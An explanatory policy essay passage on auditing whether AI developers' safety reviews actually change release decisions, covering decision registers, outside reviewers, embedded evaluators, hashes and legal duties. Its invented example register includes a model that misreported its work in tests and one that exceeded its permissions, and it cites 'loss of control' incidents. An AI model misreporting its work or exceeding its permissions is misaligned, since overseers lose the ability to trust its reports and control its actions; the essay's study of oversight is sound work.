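People judging a developer should give more weight to information it had little choice about releasing, such as court records, leaks, testimony at hearings and securities filings. Chahal and colleagues found that companies whose shares trade in the United States disclosed 14 of their 42 refuse-to-file letters, while private companies disclosed one of 35. That one disclosure appeared in a securities filing, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic likewise mentioned its delayed training run in its prospectus a month before Amodei wrote about it. Anthropic's shares are now publicly traded, so investors can expect regular filings.

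Legal duties to disclose don't produce a complete record. Even the listed drug companies did not disclose two-thirds of the letters. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that companies weigh the penalty for breaking a disclosure rule against the benefit of silence. AI developers may also reasonably decide that a two-week safety delay is too small to matter to investors, and so not disclose it.

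Leaks and lawsuits also distort the record, because angry employees and opposing lawyers look for failures. Forced disclosure is most useful when the material would have come out whether or not the safety process changed the decision. For example, a court order for the minutes of every release meeting in June would reveal both kinds of outcome. Readers can learn little about those other meetings from a leaked memo about one that went badly.

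Outsiders should also ask for the total number of decisions that reached a gate, how many times reviewers recommended a hold, and how many of those recommendations prevailed. Suppose they know of four conflicts, three that reviewers won and one that they lost. If the developer says it had ten conflicts in all, reviewers won between 30% and 90% of them, depending on the other six. If it had only five, they won between 60% and 80%. Calculating these limits doesn't require guessing how the developer chooses what to disclose, but it does require an honest total and a clear definition of "conflict".

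Totals reveal few trade secrets, so a developer that refuses to give them has less excuse than one that withholds technical details. Asking for them may also discourage concealment. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye finds that companies become willing to disclose worse news as investors become more likely to know whether a company has anything to disclose.

Finally, anyone who estimates a rate from public cases should try several assumptions about disclosure. Suppose outsiders know of five wins and one loss, an apparent rate of 83%. Dividing each count by the share of such cases that become public gives an estimate of the full record:

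| Wins that become public | Losses that become public | Estimated true rate | Total conflicts implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 91% | 22 |
| 50% | 50% | 83% | 12 |
| 75% | 33% | 69% | 10 |
| 75% | 10% | 40% | 17 |
| 75% | 3% | 17% | 40 |

The 33% and 3% rates for losses are roughly the rates at which listed and private drug companies disclosed their refuse-to-file letters. An AI developer may behave differently, but within that range the same six cases could indicate a good record or a terrible one. Chance also matters with so few cases. At a 10% leak rate, each known loss represents ten, so one more leak would cut the estimate in the fourth row from 40% to 25%.

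Instead of choosing a row, an outsider can report the point at which the conclusion changes. With five known wins and one known loss, safety probably prevailed in most conflicts unless wins were more than five times as likely as losses to become public. The developer can use the last column to respond, because a credible total of 12 conflicts would make the 17% estimate very hard to defend.

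## Keeping a complete record and having it checked

A developer can give a credible count of its conflicts only if someone recorded them as they happened. A decision register is a log of every decision that reached a gate, with the original plan, the finding, the outcome and the reasons. For Anthropic's pretraining delay, one entry would give the original start date and any advice from the security staff, the two facts outsiders most need.

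### What to write down

| Field | What the developer enters | When |
|---|---|---|
| Number, model and gate | A running number without gaps, and whether the plan is for further training, internal use or release | When the team first discusses the plan with a reviewer |
| Plan | The intended date, users and protections | Before testing starts |
| Finding | The test results and the version of the rule that applied | Before the recommendation |
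| Recommendation | "Go", or "hold" with its length or conditions | Before leadership decides |
| Decision and decider | The choice and the names of those who made it | The same day |
| Dissent | Any objection, in the objector's own words | The same day |
| Conditions and proof | Each required safeguard, its pass mark and the dated result | As the team meets each one |
| Cause of any change | Why the outcome differed from the plan | When the model goes ahead or the plan ends |

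Teams should file the plan before testing starts, because afterwards they can adjust it to suit the result. Early plans are often vague and launch dates move for ordinary reasons, so teams should be able to update the plan as long as the developer keeps every version. The last version before the finding is the best substitute for D₀, the decision the developer would have made without the safety process.

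People are most likely to disagree about the cause of a change, so the product manager and the lead reviewer should each write an account of it without seeing the other's. If one blames a shortage of chips and the other credits a failed test, an auditor learns more from the disagreement than from a sentence they agreed on. The entry should also give the day when everything except the safety work was ready, because nobody can calculate the delay caused by safety work without that date.

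### Six decisions and a public summary

An invented developer with two large models, Heron and Osprey, might have this register for one year, shortened here to the main points:

| No. | Gate and plan | Finding and recommendation | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heron, further training from 1 February | No threshold near. Go | Go | Started 1 February |
| 2 | Heron, internal use from 20 March, able to change company code | Exceeded its permissions in two tests. Hold until it can only read code | Accepted | Passed a new test and went into use on 3 April, read-only |
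| 3 | Heron, release on 1 June | Filters missed 6% of requests for help with biological weapons; the limit is 1%. Hold until they pass | Accepted | Servers ready 15 June; filters passed and model released 22 June |
| 4 | Heron Mini, release on 1 August | No new danger. Go | Go | Released 20 August after a shortage of chips |
| 5 | Osprey, internal use from 1 September | Misreported its work in 9% of tests; the limit is 4%. Hold for six weeks | Chief executive overrode; head of safety dissented | In use from 1 September |
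| 6 | Osprey, release on 1 November | Still misreported its work in 8% of tests. Do not release | Accepted | Release cancelled; base model kept for retraining |

The reviewers recommended a hold four times, and leadership agreed three times. Heron came out three weeks late. The servers caused the first two weeks of that delay, and the safety process caused the other seven days. The safety process didn't cause any of Heron Mini's 19-day delay.

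Decisions 5 and 6 concern the same fault. The process kept Osprey away from customers but not from the company's own systems.

The developer could publish this summary:

> Six decisions reached a gate this year: one on further training, two on internal use and three on release. Reviewers recommended going ahead in two cases and holding in four. Leadership accepted three of the holds and overrode the fourth, on internal use, despite a written dissent. The safety process delayed one internal use by 14 days and one release by 7 days, and required a safeguard in each case. It also blocked one release. Another release was 19 days late for other reasons.

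The summary leaves out the models' names, the test scores, the pass marks and the shortage of chips, so it gives rivals and attackers little help. Customers might still guess which launch was delayed, and a developer worried about that could wait a few months to publish it. If the developer announced only decisions 2, 3 and 6, the announcement would be accurate but would leave out the override.

Three wins and one loss favour "binding" by 16 to 1, using the earlier percentages for conflict cases. An auditor who treats the two Osprey decisions as one dispute with a split result gets the same ratio, because the win and the loss cancel out.

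### Compliance reviews

The developer writes its own register, so somebody else has to check it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines reviews in which an outside party checks whether a company follows its own framework. It does not cover reviews of whether the framework is good enough, which it calls adequacy reviews.

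The reviewer could be one of the four largest accounting firms, an evaluation firm such as METR, a law firm, a security auditor or a combination of these. Accountants are used to tracing a decision through a company's files but may not notice that a test was too easy. An evaluation firm is more likely to notice this, which is a good reason to hire both.

Homewood and colleagues divide the evidence into four kinds, and a reviewer could learn something different about decision 5 from each. Structural evidence, such as published rules and organisation charts, would show that the chief executive may override the reviewers. Procedural evidence includes the entry itself and other internal reports. Operational evidence includes interviews, in which the head of safety could describe the argument. The reviewer could use technical evidence, such as monitoring systems, to confirm that Osprey first ran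 on 1 September.

In a "minimalist" review, the reviewer looks only at structural evidence, and the company announces only that a review took place. This kind of review can't show whether the safety process constrains decisions, because the reviewer never examines one. In a "comprehensive" review, a large accounting firm and domain experts use all four kinds of evidence every 12 months. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

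Even a comprehensive review could miss whether the safety process changes decisions. If the framework allows the chief executive to override the reviewers, a company could override them every time and still comply. The company should therefore instruct whoever conducts the review to check the totals in the register. Anthropic's yearly procedural review would not do this, because it excludes "substantive outcomes".

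Companies have security reasons to limit what reviewers see. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe an Amazon Web Services insider who found a weakness during a security review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. Companies can reduce this risk by logging every file a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. A register needs less protection than model weights because an auditor can check most entries without learning how to build anything.

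### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a company for months can see more than a reviewer who visits once a year. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues.

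Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what the company removed. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. An important difference is that Anthropic chose METR, while banks can't choose their regulators.

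Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval. Anyone auditing a decision register would need at least that tier, because otherwise the company could suppress an unflattering total.

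Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement in ETV Bharat that METR's study of Anthropic's research speed that autumn was a separate project. The study is still a good guide to what insiders can find. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies let it use their models for free, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

The public version of Anthropic's August report stated one finding with more certainty than the private version, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one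 of the private indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A close call like this can determine whether a case counts as a conflict. If the official finding is "below the threshold", reviewers may have no reason to object, and an auditor will record the decision as go/go. The register should therefore include the reviewers' private wording and their range of estimates, so that an auditor can compare both with what the company published.

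In May, METR (2026) had also judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's objections included the sample size and framing of a staff survey. A company that lets an outsider publish such criticism is being open, but to find out whether the criticism had any effect, an auditor would look for a plan or finding that Anthropic changed because of it.

In 2025, for a review of a pilot risk report, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews. Existing documents are the most useful of these for checking a register, because their authors weren't writing for the reviewer.

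### Narrower access at OpenAI

Altman promised in September that outside assessors would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the research lab describes its own access as not comparable to that. Apollo Research has more time, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The terms of the three arrangements differ considerably:

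| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of internal risk teams | Selected models and training records; approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
| Limits on publishing | Narrow redactions | Redactions; staff remarks need confirmation | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

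Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it another way. Under such a rule, if the invented company's head of safety told an assessor about decision 5, the assessor would need the register entry or the minutes to publish it. Apollo may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement. Transluce will list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

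No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Those messages would be one of the best places to look for a launch date that does not appear in the official plan. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

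Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments at OpenAI checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. A follow-up that OpenAI and Transluce intend for early 2027 would come closer. It would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results inform release decisions.

Reviewers also have limited time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They left much of the analysis to AI agents because they had so much material, though they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than a human researcher's. A decision register is much smaller, so two people could probably read a year's entries and the main supporting documents themselves.

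Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can verify. A register partly avoids this problem. An auditor can establish that reviewers asked for six weeks and got none, even if experts disagree about how dangerous Osprey is. The auditor could not tell from this whether the reviewers' tests were any good.

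### Filing dates and fingerprints in advance

A developer can use a cryptographic hash to prove when it wrote a plan without showing the plan to anyone at the time. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one letter in the file gives a completely different string, and in practice nobody can reconstruct a detailed plan from its hash. The developer sends the auditor the hash on the day it files the plan. A year later it hands over the plan, and the auditor recalculates the hash to confirm that nobody has edited the plan.

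A developer could still file three plans with different launch dates and later produce the most convenient one. To prevent this, the auditor should number each decision and accept only one current plan for it. The developer can update a plan as long as the auditor receives the hashes of the updates in order.

Hashes work for models too. If the weights have the same hash at testing and at release, the company released the model that the reviewers saw. A harmless last-minute adjustment also changes the hash, so a different hash doesn't prove cheating. The filters and instructions around the model need their own hashes, since a company could switch off a required safeguard without changing the weights.

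### Whistleblowers and planted plans

Hashes can't reveal a decision that nobody filed, but employees may know about it. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't shared with senior management. Other staff may censor themselves, especially if they fear for their jobs.

OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had in some way shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He thinks the dismissals could discourage others from talking to assessors, whether or not OpenAI was justified. An auditor can lower the risk to employees by asking them for a small, checkable fact, such as the date of a release that skipped review, and then finding the proof in company records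 without naming anyone.

Auditors can also test reviewers by submitting a plan that should be rejected. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported testing the ethics boards that approve medical research this way. Its investigators invented a company and a dangerous study of a surgical gel, and submitted the study to three boards. Two rejected it and one approved it.

If reviewers approve a bad plan that was planted to test them, that is a clear warning, but rejecting a few planted plans proves less. Reviewers who notice 95% of bad plans would catch three out of three 86% of the time, and reviewers who notice only 60% would do so 22% of the time. Catching all three is therefore about four times as likely with the better reviewers.

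Planted plans also test only whether reviewers notice a danger. Executives lose no sales by refusing an imaginary product, so their refusal doesn't show that they would give up a real one. Someone outside the review team has to know about the test and stop the plan if reviewers approve it. The developer should leave planted plans out of its public totals, because readers would mistake the rejected ones for genuine blocks.

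### What the law requires

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) summarises two sets of legal duties. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers internal deployment. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

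The European Code comes closer to requiring a decision register. Signatories must give the AI Office a report on each model they put on the market, explaining why they consider the risk acceptable and how they decided to go ahead. The report covers much of the finding, the decision and the reasons, but not what the company planned to do before the finding. A company may never write such a report for a model it blocks.

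SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic changed its security rule eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. When a change comes that close to a release, a company could meet the deadline and still explain the change only after the release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety rules and incident reports.

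A developer could fulfil all of these duties without telling anyone how many decisions had changed or how often its reviewers had asked for a hold.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, includes independent assessments of companies' safety controls. Amodei wants legislation that requires both auditing and embedded evaluators. A law requiring either could also require yearly totals of decisions, holds and overrides. This would add little work, since the auditor would already be reading the files.

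Lawsuits may reveal more detail. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case goes far enough, OpenAI may have to hand over internal messages about particular releases. The court would see only the records relevant to the claims, which may be a small and unflattering part of the whole.

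### What public ratings measure

Public ratings compare companies' safety practices, and some readers may take a high grade as a sign that safety concerns prevail when people inside the company disagree. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators. A panel of seven experts gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each.

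None of the 37 indicator titles mentions changed decisions. The closest are "Risk Treatment" and "Risk Governance". The experts worked from public material and companies' answers to a survey, so they could not count internal holds and overrides. They noticed that the frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority, and concluded that the frameworks have "weak teeth".

The index recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. This would make the group's objections formally binding, but could increase the pressure on the group not to object. An auditor would then need to compare early drafts of the group's findings with the final ones, because disagreement between the group and leadership would no longer appear as an override.

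Stelling and colleagues scored 12 safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

These scores measure what companies have promised, which, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, may not reflect what they do. A company could ignore an excellent framework, or have strict reviewers despite a vague one. Vague promises also make conduct harder to check. Stelling and colleagues found that many companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pauses, and a promise only to consider a pause is very hard to break.

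A future rating could give credit for publishing checked totals of decisions, holds and overrides. It shouldn't give extra credit for a high number of blocks, because companies could then improve their grades by proposing models they never meant to release.

### How a register fails

Even if no one is rating it, a developer might plan a launch it doesn't intend to carry out, so that its reviewers can block it and look strict. Such a plan can look genuine on paper, so an auditor should check for the preparations that usually precede a real launch, such as reserved servers, draft prices, briefed sales staff and promises to customers. If a blocked model had none of these a week before its supposed launch, the auditor should not count the block as a changed decision.

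Teams can also file misleading first plans. A team that expects to be ready in June can file a launch date of 1 May and credit the extra month to safety, or leave out a safeguard it always meant to include so that reviewers will require it. The auditor can compare the filed plan with what the team told suppliers and customers. The auditor can also compare delays between launches that were held and launches whose plans reviewers approved without conditions. If the held launches slip by 33 days on average and the others by 25, the holds probably account for only about eight days of delay. That estimate will be rough if there are only a handful of launches.

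Staff may write less honestly if they know that an auditor or a court could read their notes. A reviewer who would have written "this is dangerous" may write "some questions remain" and raise the real objection only in conversation. The company can reduce this problem by having each reviewer choose "go" or "hold", with a one-line reason, before any discussion, because "hold" is much harder to soften than a paragraph of explanation. The auditor could also read the notes on site without taking copies and ask the reviewers in private whether the notes match what they said.

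The most serious failure is a decision that never enters the register. A team might call a release a "research preview", describe internal use as testing, or divide a large update into pieces too small to require review. It might also go ahead before the review, as Microsoft did with its early GPT-4 test in India.

The auditor should start from server logs, computing bills and product announcements, not the company's register of decisions. These sources identify models that actually ran, and each model should match a numbered decision in the register. If the logs contain eight models that passed a gate and the register covers only six, the auditor should ask about the other two first. Blocked models may never appear in the logs of public products, but their training will appear in the computing bills. This check needs broad access to internal systems, so an assessor who can see only the models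 and documents the company selected can't do it.
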